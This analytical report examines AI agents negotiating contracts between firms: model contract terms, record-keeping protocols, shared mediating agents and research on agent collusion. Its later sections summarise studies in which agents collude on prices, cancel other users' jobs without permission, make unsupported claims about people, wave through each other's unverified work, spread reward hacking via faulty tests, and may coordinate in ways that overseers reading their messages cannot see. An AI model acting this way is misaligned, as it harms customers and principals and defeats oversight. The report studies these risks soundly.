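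The precedent is weaker for agents that bargain. The European acknowledgement confirmed only that a message was in the right format and made sense as a message, so a correctly formatted order for 5,000 tents would have passed. The agreement left the content of the deals to other contracts. UNCITRAL warned in 1991 that, with automation, a mistaken message might escape both companies' notice until they had acted on the contract. A South African draft in its survey sensibly made the sender responsible for a faulty message unless the error was reasonably obvious and the recipient should have caught it.

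### Draft terms for AI agents

The UN model law contains nothing that a company could paste into a contract. The European Law Institute, an independent body that writes model rules, is working with UNCITRAL to draft clauses for automated contracting. The institute aims to fill the gap by March 2027, according to its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) describe a framework agreement as a "private rulebook" for two firms. They expect firms to add their model terms to a wider contract. The text is version 7, a working draft dated 28 May 2026 that the ELI has not yet approved.

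If the retailer and Cascade agree the rules in advance, they first have to decide which agents may take part. The drafters call these agents "eligible automated systems". The firms can list particular systems in an annex, set technical specifications or functional requirements, or admit any system suitable for making or performing contracts. A list is easy to check but goes out of date whenever a vendor replaces a model. Functional requirements last longer, and they could improve oversight more because the firms could require every agent to log its offers or to stop for a person when the quantity exceeds a certain limit.

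A firm that uses an ineligible agent breaks a warranty, and the draft has three alternatives for what happens next:

- The agent's actions fall outside the agreement, and ordinary law governs them.
- The firm is in breach of contract.
- The firm must honour what the agent did and cover the other firm's losses. The agreement can also bar it from pleading that the outcome was unexpected.

The first alternative looks unwise, because a firm that found the agreement inconvenient could escape it by switching software. American gas companies used a similar rule for messages. Under a trading partner agreement from the North American Energy Standards Board, a transmission outside the agreed types had "no force or effect between the parties". That rule works for messages because the receiver can see which type has arrived, but Cascade can't easily tell which model wrote an offer.

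Each firm must also set up its agent to match the limits in the agreement, and warrants that it has. If the agreement caps orders at 1,000 tents, the retailer must set that cap in its agent. Cascade can't check the settings, so the warranty helps mainly after something has gone wrong, by giving Cascade a claim for breach.

Both firms then promise not to challenge a deal only because no authorised person supervised the agent. The drafters accept that a contract can't make itself legally valid, but the parties can agree not to raise this objection. The retailer could no longer argue that nobody in its office had seen the order, though it could still plead fraud or mistake.

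This promise is risky for firms that want a person to approve large orders. If the retailer's agent skipped the approval and the retailer objected, Cascade would reply that the retailer had promised not to complain about missing supervision. The retailer could answer that the draft preserves objections based on other terms of the contract, but adding a sentence that makes a skipped approval a separate ground of objection would avoid the argument.

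### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

Most versions of the draft release a firm from its agent's action only if the action was an "unexpected outcome". The drafters call defining this term one of the most challenging aspects of automated contracting, and they offer three definitions.

Suppose the retailer's staff want 500 tents, but their agent orders 5,000 from Cascade at $91.68 each. The bill is $458,400 instead of $45,840. Cascade receives the message exactly as the agent wrote it, so nothing went wrong in transmission.

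Under one definition, an action is unexpected if the contract does not allow it. If the contract caps orders at 1,000 tents, the order is unexpected, and Cascade can confirm this from its own copy. If the cap is 10,000, the order is not unexpected, even if the retailer did not want the tents.

Another definition depends on what the parties could reasonably have expected, given the nature of the agent and the purposes for which they agreed to use it. An order for 5,000 tents would probably qualify if the retailer had never bought more than 600 at once. This version can cover mistakes that nobody thought to set a limit for, but it gives the firms more to argue about. But the definition concerns the action "in a specific instance", which should stop Cascade from arguing that everybody expects language models to make errors.

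The remaining definition compares the action with the parameters or objectives that the user set in line with the contract. If the retailer told its agent to buy 500 tents, the order for 5,000 is unexpected, but if an employee typed 5,000 by mistake, the agent did what it was told and the retailer has no excuse. Cascade can't tell which happened, because the retailer holds the settings and the log. The retailer also has $412,560 at stake in what those records contain.

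The agreement could require the retailer to hand over the settings and logs it relies on. UNCITRAL's guide leaves firms free to agree on disclosure duties like this and notes that the rules of algorithmic trading platforms already include them. But it also notes that when an outside vendor is involved, the information may be unavailable or protected from disclosure. A definition based on the contract avoids this problem because both firms already have the evidence. For firms that don't know each other well, it is the safest of the three definitions, provided they write down a cap.

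### Who has to keep the 5,000 tents

The draft's four options for the attribution term all start from the rule that a firm bears the legal effects of what its agent does. They differ in how the firm can avoid those effects. The table assumes the order was unexpected.

| | Does the order bind the retailer? | Who must give notice? | What if notice is late? | Can Cascade refuse to release the retailer? |
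|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | No | Nobody | Not applicable | No |
| Option B | Yes, unless both firms agree otherwise | The retailer, if it objects | Not specified, but the order still binds unless Cascade agrees to drop it | Yes |
| Option C | No, unless the retailer chooses to accept it | The retailer, whether it rejects or accepts | Not specified | No |
| Option D | No, if the retailer gives prompt notice | The retailer | The order binds the retailer | No |

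Suppose the agent places the order on Monday and Cascade starts cutting fabric on Wednesday.

Option A favors the retailer most. The order never binds the retailer, and the retailer doesn't have to tell anyone, so Cascade could sew and ship 5,000 tents before learning that it had no sale. Cascade can dispute whether the order met the definition, but if it did, Cascade's consent doesn't matter. Cascade might recover its costs if the retailer had failed to put the agreed cap into its agent, since that would break the warranty. The draft doesn't specify whether a firm that set its agent's limits wrongly can still plead an unexpected outcome, and the firms would do well to settle that too.

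Under Option B, the retailer must notify Cascade promptly so that both firms can review what the agent did, and the order is cancelled only if they both agree. The retailer argues that it couldn't reasonably have expected this order given the agent's agreed purposes, so it doesn't need a definition of an unexpected outcome. Cascade can refuse even if the argument is good, which would leave the retailer with whatever ordinary law offers. Between firms that don't expect to deal again, this is little more than a duty to talk. A supplier that hopes to sell the retailer tents next year has a better reason to be flexible. Option B is the only option that has both firms examine the agent's action together, although they do so only after the agents have committed them.

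Option C lets the retailer keep or reject the order, as long as it promptly tells Cascade which. If the market price of tents jumps to $110 on Tuesday, the retailer can keep all 5,000 and profit from its agent's mistake, and if the price falls to $80, it can reject them. Cascade has in effect given the retailer a free bet on the price of tents for as long as the retailer's notice would still count as prompt.

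The draft also doesn't explain what happens under Option C if the retailer writes late or never writes. Option D expressly makes the order binding in that case and Option C does not, so under Option C the retailer probably isn't bound by the order but may owe Cascade for losses caused by its delay. A court could disagree, and $458,400 is a large sum to leave uncertain.

Under Option D, the order binds the retailer unless it gives prompt notice. The retailer could still keep an order that turned out well by staying quiet, but Cascade would at least know whether the order was binding once the time for notice had passed. Option D also gives the retailer a reason to check its agent's orders daily, since a quarterly spending review would come far too late.

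The draft doesn't define "prompt" or specify whether time runs from the order or from when somebody notices it. The firms should agree on a specific time limit. The limit of one business day in the European EDI agreement would work here, because Cascade would hear by Tuesday, before it cut any fabric.

None of the four options reduces the order to the 500 tents the retailer wanted. If the retailer gets out of the order, it has no tents and must order again or negotiate a smaller sale.

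Options A, C and D also give the retailer more protection than article 8, the UN model law's optional rule on unexpected actions, because they release the retailer even if Cascade had no reason to suspect a mistake. Cascade would lose the sale even if it reasonably thought that a growing chain was stocking up for summer. This may be fair if both firms use agents and are equally likely to need the protection, but it is harder to defend if only one firm uses an agent.

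Option D with a written cap and a fixed deadline seems best for most pairs of firms. It lets a firm undo an obvious accident without leaving the other firm in doubt for weeks. Like article 8, it wouldn't help a retailer that overpaid within its own limits.

### Firms without an agreement

A framework agreement binds only the firms that signed it. If Cascade ordered fabric for 5,000 tents from a mill on Monday afternoon, the retailer's notice on Tuesday wouldn't cancel that order. The drafters accept that their attribution term has no effect on third parties. An agreement between the retailer and Cascade also doesn't help customers or rival suppliers whom their agents might harm.

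Many firms won't have an agreement. A retailer that finds its suppliers through a directory, as in the prototype, may never have dealt with any of them before. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner advise against writing a framework agreement for a single deal because of the cost. In 1991, UNCITRAL similarly concluded that EDI contracts could work within a closed network but were unlikely to solve the same problems in an open one. In its newer guide, UNCITRAL found that firms mainly used automated contracting for routine, low-risk deals under agreed frameworks, but it expected AI to extend the practice to deals with no framework.

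Supporters reply that a platform can supply the missing agreement. Each firm accepts the platform's rules when it joins, and those rules then govern deals between any two members. Covering every possible pairing of 50 buyers and 50 suppliers would take 2,500 separate agreements, but only 100 acceptances of a platform's rules. The European EDI agreement already allowed a whole group of companies to adopt it together, and the European Law Institute's draft is also suitable for platforms.

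Platform rules can also offer remedies that two firms would struggle to arrange, such as reversing erroneous trades, which some trading platforms' rules allow. A platform needs such a rule in place before it cancels trades, or it may lose in court as Quoine did.

This is a good reply for firms that meet on a platform. It doesn't help when a buyer's agent finds a supplier on a different platform, or through an open directory that nobody runs as a market. The agents could perhaps begin by accepting published standard terms on their firms' behalf. But whether that acceptance binds the firms would depend on the default rules of attribution, so an agreement made by agents can never replace those rules entirely.

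### When the stronger firm writes the terms

A large buyer may present its framework agreement to small suppliers and refuse to change it. Many suppliers would probably sign without negotiating, as with Walmart's standard terms. A buyer could choose Option C and the definition based on its own private settings. Its suppliers would then carry much of the risk from the buyer's agent and have no way to check the buyer's excuses. MediaLaws raises a similar concern about smaller businesses that lack the negotiating power of large corporations.

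One remedy is for an industry body to write the terms. NAESB (1997) records that a task force voted ten to seven, with one abstention, in favour of a model trading partner agreement for the gas industry. Pipeline companies voted four to one against it, while the end users, local distributors and producers who voted all supported it. The pipeline companies had to argue their case in a room with their customers. Most small suppliers get no such discussion when a buyer sends them its terms.

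Public authorities can also sponsor model terms. *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the European Commission was weighing whether to bring the UN model law into EU law or rely on softer tools such as voluntary contract terms. The Commission has since started work on model terms. In its call for experts, it singled out small and medium-sized firms as users who need support (Bertuzzi, April 2026, *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission*). The expert group began work in July 2026, according to the Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, and the European Law Institute is due to speak at a public webinar on the terms on 9 December.

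Neutrally drafted terms won't protect a small supplier if the stronger firm can choose among them. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner warn that the balance between the two firms depends on adopting the terms on recognition, attribution and risk together, but they also let firms adopt single terms and choose among the options. The Commission's group could help small firms more by recommending one complete package, such as a contractual cap with Option D and a one-day deadline. A large buyer could still insist on different terms, but it would have to ask for the change openly, and the supplier would know what it was giving up.

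## The view that a neutral third party should keep the record

A framework agreement can require the retailer and Cascade to keep logs, but each firm keeps its own. If they have a dispute, each will produce the files that help its case. Supporters of a neutral record want a third party that both firms trust to hold the evidence of what the agents agreed and to decide any dispute about it.

The firms' own signed records can prove a deal if both records survive and both firms hand them over. But a small supplier may have kept only an invoice, and a firm that expects to lose has a reason to say its logs are missing. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026), enforcement without a reliable record becomes an argument about "whose records to believe".

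Agents can also make mistakes faster than anyone can sort them out. In the American Arbitration Association's May 2026 podcast *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, then the association's president, gave the example of a manufacturer that configures its purchasing agent wrongly. Over one weekend, the agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers and accepts a clause that makes the manufacturer pay for claims against a supplier, even when the supplier is at fault. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. By the time anybody notices, the manufacturer has ratified most of the deals, which means it has adopted them by taking the benefits. With a shared record, a court could consider ratification and authority without first having to establish what the 12,000 contracts contained, though the record wouldn't have stopped the agent.

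### The Legal Context Protocol

The association is a non-profit that has administered disputes since 1926. In June 2026 it and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that serves the legal industry, launched the Legal Context Protocol, a free standard for attaching legal terms to agents' purchases. Google, IBM and Wayfair are among the founding contributors. The protocol has four levels, with the higher ones meant for larger commitments.

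Suppose Cascade's terms let a buyer return unused tents within 30 days, and the retailer's agent buys 100 tents at $91.68 each on those terms. Three weeks after delivery, the retailer tries to return 20 of them, worth $1,833.60. Cascade refuses and points to its website, where the terms now allow only 14 days.

At level 1, Cascade publishes its terms at a standard address on its website, and the retailer's agent reads them and pays. The retailer can show the copy its agent saved, but Cascade can reply that the copy is wrong, and the protocol provides no way to settle the dispute. According to the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, this favours whichever firm kept better records, typically the larger one. No binding court decision has established that an agent's purchase at this level counts as its owner's acceptance of the terms.

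Level 2 adds a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a document. Changing one character of the terms produces a different fingerprint. Before buying, the retailer's agent calculates the fingerprint and checks it against the one Cascade published, and it then goes into the payment record. In the dispute, the retailer recalculates the fingerprint from its saved copy. A match proves that the 30-day version was on offer, so Cascade loses that argument. But nobody can recover a document from its fingerprint, so a retailer that had lost its copy would have nothing to compare.

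At level 3, the retailer's agent also signs the fingerprint, the details of the deal and the time. The signature shows that somebody with the retailer's key accepted the terms, so it would matter more if the retailer were trying to escape them. In the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, a buyer commits to spend $25,000 a year. Its policy requires human approval above $10,000, so a person reads the terms before the agent signs. Under the same policy, the agent would sign the $9,168 tent order by itself.

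When a person approves a deal, they may read a summary while the agent signs something else. The Legal Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* therefore require the document on the person's screen to be byte-for-byte identical to the one the agent signs.

Level 4 of the Legal Context Protocol adds a route for complaints. Cascade's file could name the association's commercial arbitration rules, a place of arbitration and a contact for filing. The retailer would then know where to take its claim for $1,833.60, though arbitration might cost more than that. Level 4 also allows for escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller performs, and for software that compares what the seller promised with what it delivered.

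The retailer and Cascade each keep their own copy of the terms throughout. The association helps maintain the standard but doesn't store the contract by default, so the protocol is more a way to check private records than a neutral archive. This matters most for negotiated deals, because a seller can deliver confidential terms, including a price for one customer, through a link that should expire within minutes. Integra Ledger's own implementation deliberately doesn't preserve those terms, so the retailer's agent has to save its copy during the deal.

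### What the makers leave unsolved

McCormack acknowledged that the protocol doesn't deal with hallucinations or other model mistakes and takes no account of how good either firm's agent is. An agent may, in McCormack's phrase, "hallucinate authority" and agree to something its owner never allowed. The signature would still be valid, but a court would have to decide whether the agent had authority.

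If the retailer's agent accepted $94 a tent, the protocol would only produce excellent evidence that the retailer owed it.

The evidence that the protocol's makers expect the firms to hold after a level 4 deal also leaves out the offers and counteroffers. It consists of the terms, the published file, the signed acceptance, the receipt, the buyer's policy and the route for disputes. If Cascade's agent falsely claimed that three other retailers wanted the tents, the retailer would need its own log of the messages to prove it.

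### Two internet-drafts

Two proposals partly address this idea. Both are internet-drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. Drafts expire within six months, and the IETF says they should be cited only as "work in progress". Both are individual proposals, not IETF standards.

Stone (2026), in *ATXN*, would have each transaction produce a signed bundle with five parts:

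- what the buyer wants and its budget
- the limits on its agent
- the authorisation to pay
- proof of delivery
- a period during which the buyer can revoke the deal

An independent body can decide a dispute only if somebody with no stake in the deal can verify every part of it. In Stone's example, a consumer's agent buys running shoes and FedEx signs the proof of delivery.

This record is fuller than the Legal Context Protocol's because it includes the agent's limits, but some of those limits must be kept secret. The shopper's bundle contains a $50 ceiling next to the $42 price, so a retailer using the scheme would have to hide its own ceiling from Cascade while their agents were still bargaining. The bundle also would not catch every mistake. If a language model writes instructions its owner never intended, the signatures will still be valid. Stone accepts this as a remaining risk for all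 but the largest deals.

Stone also reports that most business between agents in 2026 runs on platforms that vouch for their users without this kind of signature. Under the draft, the two firms can rely on those platforms' records between themselves, but an independent body can't base a ruling on them. If Stone is right, most current deals would not qualify for the draft's strongest protection.

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) covers what happens after a firm complains. One firm's agent files a claim, the other firm's agent responds, both submit evidence, and a panel issues a decision that people and software can both read. The panel can include AI judges. In Kotecha's sample decision, two AI judges and a human award $5,000 for a slow service. The draft expired in April 2026.

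### Reading the reasoning and stopping the talks

| | What the neutral party can see | Whether it can stop a live negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Context Protocol | The terms and whatever the firms submit in a dispute | No |
| Stone's draft | The signed bundle, including the agent's limits | No, though a dispute can freeze payment after the agents commit |
| Kotecha's draft | The evidence the firms submit | No, because the process starts when a firm files a claim |

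None of the three gives an outsider access to the agents' reasoning while they bargain. Kotecha's panel may ask for more evidence, possibly including an agent's logs, but only once there is a dispute. The association describes its protocol as "an audit trail" that doesn't slow or block a deal. Under the Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy*, the buyer's own software and staff hold the power to halt a deal before signing, and the buyer normally keeps its policy private. Stone lets a buyer revoke a deal before it becomes final, but the obligation has already formed by then, so revoking starts a dispute rather than cancelling the order.

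These schemes preserve evidence, but a firm that wants someone to watch both agents needs a neutral party with much more access.

### One agent for both firms

In a stronger version of this view, a single agent, or a marketplace that runs the agents, would serve both the retailer and Cascade. It would have access to the retailer's maximum price of $94 and Cascade's minimum of $89, so it could immediately propose the midpoint, $91.50.

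*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving all users with teams in which each user had an agent. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings where users shared something scarce, and tested up to five models in each. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could message each other.

| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
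|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for merging code before a release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent followed it about twice as often as the teams did.

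As the number of users sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the group bookings, Claude Opus 5 agents made unsupported claims about people in 58% of runs.

This is good evidence that separate agents can waste a shared resource, but it applies only partly to bargaining. Paliskara and colleagues chose situations in which users' requests competed but left room for compromise, and they mostly scored the result for the group. When the retailer and Cascade bargain over price, every dollar the retailer saves is a dollar Cascade loses. Each tent creates a total gain of $5 at any price between $89 and $94. A shared agent can make sure the deal happens, but it can't make both firms better off by changing the price within that range.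 It can help more when the firms also negotiate delivery dates and quantities. If Cascade has spare capacity in February and the retailer has an empty warehouse, an agent that knows both facts could arrange an early delivery that saves both firms money.

The single agent's advantage also wasn't fixed. Better instructions raised the Claude Opus 5 teams in the clinic to 95.3%, above the single agent. In the group bookings, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a rule that an agent couldn't check out until it had read its messages. With the rule, 73.1% of the failed Claude Opus 5 runs succeeded, against 45.5% when they were rerun without it. A marketplace could enforce such a rule between two firms' agents without knowing either side's price limit.

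### Telling the mediator the truth

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to bargaining. Two agents with different goods and private values traded in 30 simulated markets, either directly or through a mediator. The mediator was another copy of the same model, told to maximise the total gain. It proposed a trade, and each agent privately accepted or refused.

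When the mediator knew exactly how much each side valued the goods, the results came close to the maximum. When it knew only each side's order of preference, or nothing about their values, the agents did better by talking directly, because they could learn about each other while negotiating. The experimenters also changed the agents' instructions and how they communicated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mediator's knowledge. Still, a mediator seems to be useful only when it has accurate private information.

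In the experiment, the mediator's information was always true. A real retailer would have a reason to lie. If it reported a ceiling of $90 and the shared agent split the difference with Cascade's $89, the retailer would pay $89.50 instead of $91.50 and save $200 on the order. Cascade has the same incentive to lie. If the retailer reported $90 and Cascade reported a floor of $91, the shared agent would conclude that no deal was possible.

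Better software can't remove this problem. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each privately know what the item is worth to them, and neither is certain that a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. A shared agent would do better if it could read the firms' real instructions instead of asking for their limits, but staff who knew this could write a false ceiling into the instructions.

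### The marketplace operator as overseer

A marketplace is a more likely overseer than a shared agent, since firms already use marketplaces. Its operator can admit only verified firms, log every offer, hold payments and suspend an agent that breaks the rules. The operator can therefore stop both agents at once, which neither firm can do.

How much the marketplace operator can see depends on who runs the agents. If the retailer and Cascade bring their own, the operator only carries messages. It sees no more of this deal than the two firms do, although it can compare the messages with those in thousands of other deals. To read the agents' reasoning, it has to run them itself. Erdogan and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at Anthropic in December 2025, in which Claude agents traded for about 70 employees for a week and closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Because all the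 participants worked for Anthropic, the experiment is little evidence of whether rival companies would trust one operator with their price limits.

Firms would have good reasons to hesitate, because the operator would know every supplier's lowest price and every buyer's highest, and a leak could cost a firm far more than one bad deal. In a separate bargaining experiment, Erdogan and colleagues let both agents see both limits. Claude Opus 5.5 agents split the gains almost evenly if they had time to talk. With Grok 4.7, a seller who made the first offer took 98.7% of the gains, which in the tent deal would mean a price of about $93.94.

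The operator also has its own interests. If it charges a percentage of the price, it earns more when the retailer pays more. If it charges a flat fee for each completed deal, it would prefer a poor bargain to none. A bank that runs a marketplace, as Sber does, may also lend to the firms that trade there, and it would find their true price ceilings useful as a lender.

McCormack argued that the American Arbitration Association is a credible neutral because it has no commercial stake in the volume of transactions. That is a fair point, but the association earns fees from arbitration, and Integra Ledger's implementation of the protocol sends disputes to it. Sellers can leave out a dispute clause or name another body, which limits the conflict of interest. The same concern is stronger for the internet-drafts. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs the first service built on the dispute draft, and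 the arbitrator in Stone's running-shoe example has an address at Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI.

Doing the work in one place also means that one failure can affect many firms. If the marketplace goes down, none of its members can trade, and if an intruder gets in, all of their limits may be exposed. A fault in a shared agent could affect every deal it handles. Stone tries to reduce this risk for timestamps by requiring at least three of five separate authorities to sign, but acknowledges that they could collude. The Legal Context Protocol largely avoids the problem because each firm keeps its own copy.

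Firms could get part of the benefit without giving an operator their secrets if they fingerprinted more than the contract terms. Before the negotiation, the retailer would lodge a fingerprint of its agent's instructions with a neutral party, and afterwards a fingerprint of the logs. It would first need to add random text to each file so that nobody could find the ceiling by testing guesses against the fingerprint. The neutral party would learn nothing about the $94. But if the retailer later claimed that it had told its agent to buy 500 tents and not 5,000, it would have to produce the instructions, and Cascade could check them against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten them.

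## The view that public authorities must guard against collusion

A neutral record is useful when two firms dispute a deal, but some harmful deals benefit both firms. Suppose Cascade's agent offers the tents at $90 instead of $91.68, provided the retailer never sells them for less than $150, and adds that every other shop stocking them has accepted the same condition. If the retailer's agent accepts, the retailer pays less and no longer has to match its rivals' discounts, Cascade's tents stop appearing in clearance sales, and campers pay more. Reviewers at the two firms could read every message, see a good price from a verified supplier, and have little reason to complain.

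Deals like this are a form of collusion. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, examines how agents from different organisations can fail together. The report notes that collusion, unlike most of these failures, typically benefits the firm that deployed the agent, at consumers' expense. Such a firm has little reason to adopt controls against collusion, so the report concludes that shared rules must require them. But the firms themselves write framework agreements, and a marketplace's operator, which earns fees from the firms, sets its terms. Customers have no say in either, so supporters of this view want a body that answers to the public.

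Joint oversight can even make collusion easier. Suppose Summit, Cascade and Alpine sell through a marketplace that, for accountability, shows every member the full log of offers. Each supplier can then see a rival's price cut immediately and match it, so a supplier that expects its rivals to do this gains little by cutting its price.

### Three situations that people call collusion

The word covers situations with different victims:

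- Rival sellers' agents hold prices up. Summit's and Cascade's agents both stop at $93.50, though each could go lower, and the retailer overpays.
- A buyer's agent carries one supplier's quotes to another. The retailer's agent did this in the prototype to push prices down, but suppliers who learn each other's prices through a shared customer could also use them to stop competing.
- Two opposing agents favour each other. The retailer's agent and Cascade's agent go easy on each other, and at least one of their employers loses money.

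A firm that loses money has every reason to investigate its own agent, but sellers that earn more because their agents have stopped competing do not. The case for public oversight is therefore much stronger in the second situation, which is also the one most of the experiments study.

### Sellers that see only each other's prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms, with a separate agent for each. After every period, each agent received both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also software.

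The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. One version repeated that profit mattered most, and the other added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could earn more in a given period by changing only its own price. With the first version, the two firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist that owned them both.

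To find out why prices were high, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence in favour of undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. So the agents' notes on price wars were a cause of the high prices, though probably not the only one. The result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

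A merchant could collude in this way without meaning to. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no. Several honest merchants could get that answer, let the model set their prices and end up overcharging their customers.

Agents can also avoid competing by dividing a market among themselves, as agents that sold several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). A retailer would find this harder to notice than a high price, because some suppliers would simply seem uninterested in its order.

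Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether the effect would persist when the sellers differed, as real firms do. They used versions of an open model, DeepSeek-R1, and told some agents to value long-run profit ("patient" in the table) and others to care mainly about immediate profit ("impatient").

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
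| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In the last row, inviting five suppliers nearly removed the problem, which is some reassurance for buyers. But the retailer in the prototype had three verified suppliers, the number at which prices rose most. Using models of different sizes didn't help, because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed.

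The most important result for oversight is that the excess fell from 22% to 7% when one agent knew less about its rival's past prices. Suppliers in a private negotiation usually know even less, because they see only their own offers and whatever the buyer tells them. Collusion is therefore less likely between the tent suppliers than in these experiments. The result is also a good argument against a marketplace log that every seller can read.

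### Sellers that can talk to each other

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues let sellers' agents exchange messages. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers, and the researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price.

| Condition | Average price |
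|---|---|
| Sellers could not message each other | $87.71 |
| Sellers could message each other | $90.52 |
| All sellers ran on GPT-4.1 | $91.44 |
| All sellers ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 |
| Sellers ran on a mix of the two | $89.37 |
| An overseer read the sellers' messages | $86.24 |
| A message from the CEO demanded high margins | $96.26 |
| Both the overseer and the CEO's message | $96.16 |

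Sellers that could talk asked for higher prices and tried to coordinate more often. The effect on the prices buyers paid is less certain, because the margins of error for the first two rows overlap, and the talking sellers made less profit overall. The margins also overlap for the rows on different models, so these results don't establish that sellers on the same model collude more.

The CEO's message, which told the agents that the company would decommission them if they failed to keep up healthy margins, had a much clearer effect. The overseer lowered the price by $4.28 without the message and by only $0.10 with it. The sellers knew that they could lose their trading licences for colluding, and the overseer could cut their messages to five characters. These models are now old, and a newer one might respond differently. Still, an investigator would do well to read the firm's instructions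 to its agent before the agent's messages, since a sales manager could easily write a similar threat without thinking of collusion.

Reid and colleagues warn that agents may also coordinate in ways their messages don't reveal, and that training agents to keep their messages clean could encourage this.

### Agents that favour each other over their principals

The evidence that opposing agents will side with each other is much thinner. The closest experiment, Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), paired agents that had to check each other's work. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. The log never fitted into the short messages they could exchange, so the rule always required them to reject, but the reward usually favoured accepting. Once a pair had accepted each other's work twice, Cahyono saved their history and tried different ways of breaking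 the habit.

Even after a notice that the reward had ended, pairs of agents on the three models tested still accepted each other's unverified work in 56%, 97% and 100% of rounds. When there was no reward, replacing one agent with a fresh copy stopped the mutual acceptance because the new agent always refused, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its own decisions. When the reward continued, many of the new agents also began accepting unverified work. Wiping both agents' memories stopped the behavior, as did letting them send complete logs. With complete logs, the agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty.

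If the retailer's and Cascade's agents dealt with each other every week and skipped the same check each time, replacing the retailer's agent might not be enough, and the firms should also find out why the agents skipped it. But Cahyono's agents could both earn the reward by accepting, whereas any extra dollar for Cascade comes from the retailer. Cahyono also tried two market settings, but neither gave a usable test because fresh agents didn't compete reliably enough to serve as a comparison.

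*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread from one agent to another. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking their instructions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

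These agents were teammates who worked on the same problems and shared a record of each other's solutions, so the experiments are weak evidence about agents negotiating for a buyer and a seller. The results are more relevant to a firm that runs dozens of sales agents with a shared memory, where a trick that works for one agent could spread to all of them.

A shared identity doesn't seem to create much loyalty between agents. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a group label made agents favour their own group by only about 2 points out of 10 when being generous meant giving something up. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) told agents which model family the others belonged to and reported less cooperation. There is little reason so far to expect two agents to betray their employers because they run on the same model.

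An agent can also fail its principal without favouring anyone. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) gives the example of a car seller's agent that truthfully answers when a buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price. The seller loses money, but there is no collusion for a public authority to investigate.

### Agreements and parallel prices

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even if they never reach an agreement. Competition law doesn't forbid high prices as such. If Summit sees that Cascade charges $93.50 and independently decides to do the same, it has broken neither law. Lawyers call this parallel conduct.

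The legal line between independent pricing and agreement is awkward for pricing agents. If two firms independently set up agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which only watched each other's prices, customers could pay nearly as much as under a cartel, yet the firms would probably have done nothing illegal. If the agents wrote to each other and promised to hold their prices, that would look much more like an agreement, although no person would have made it.

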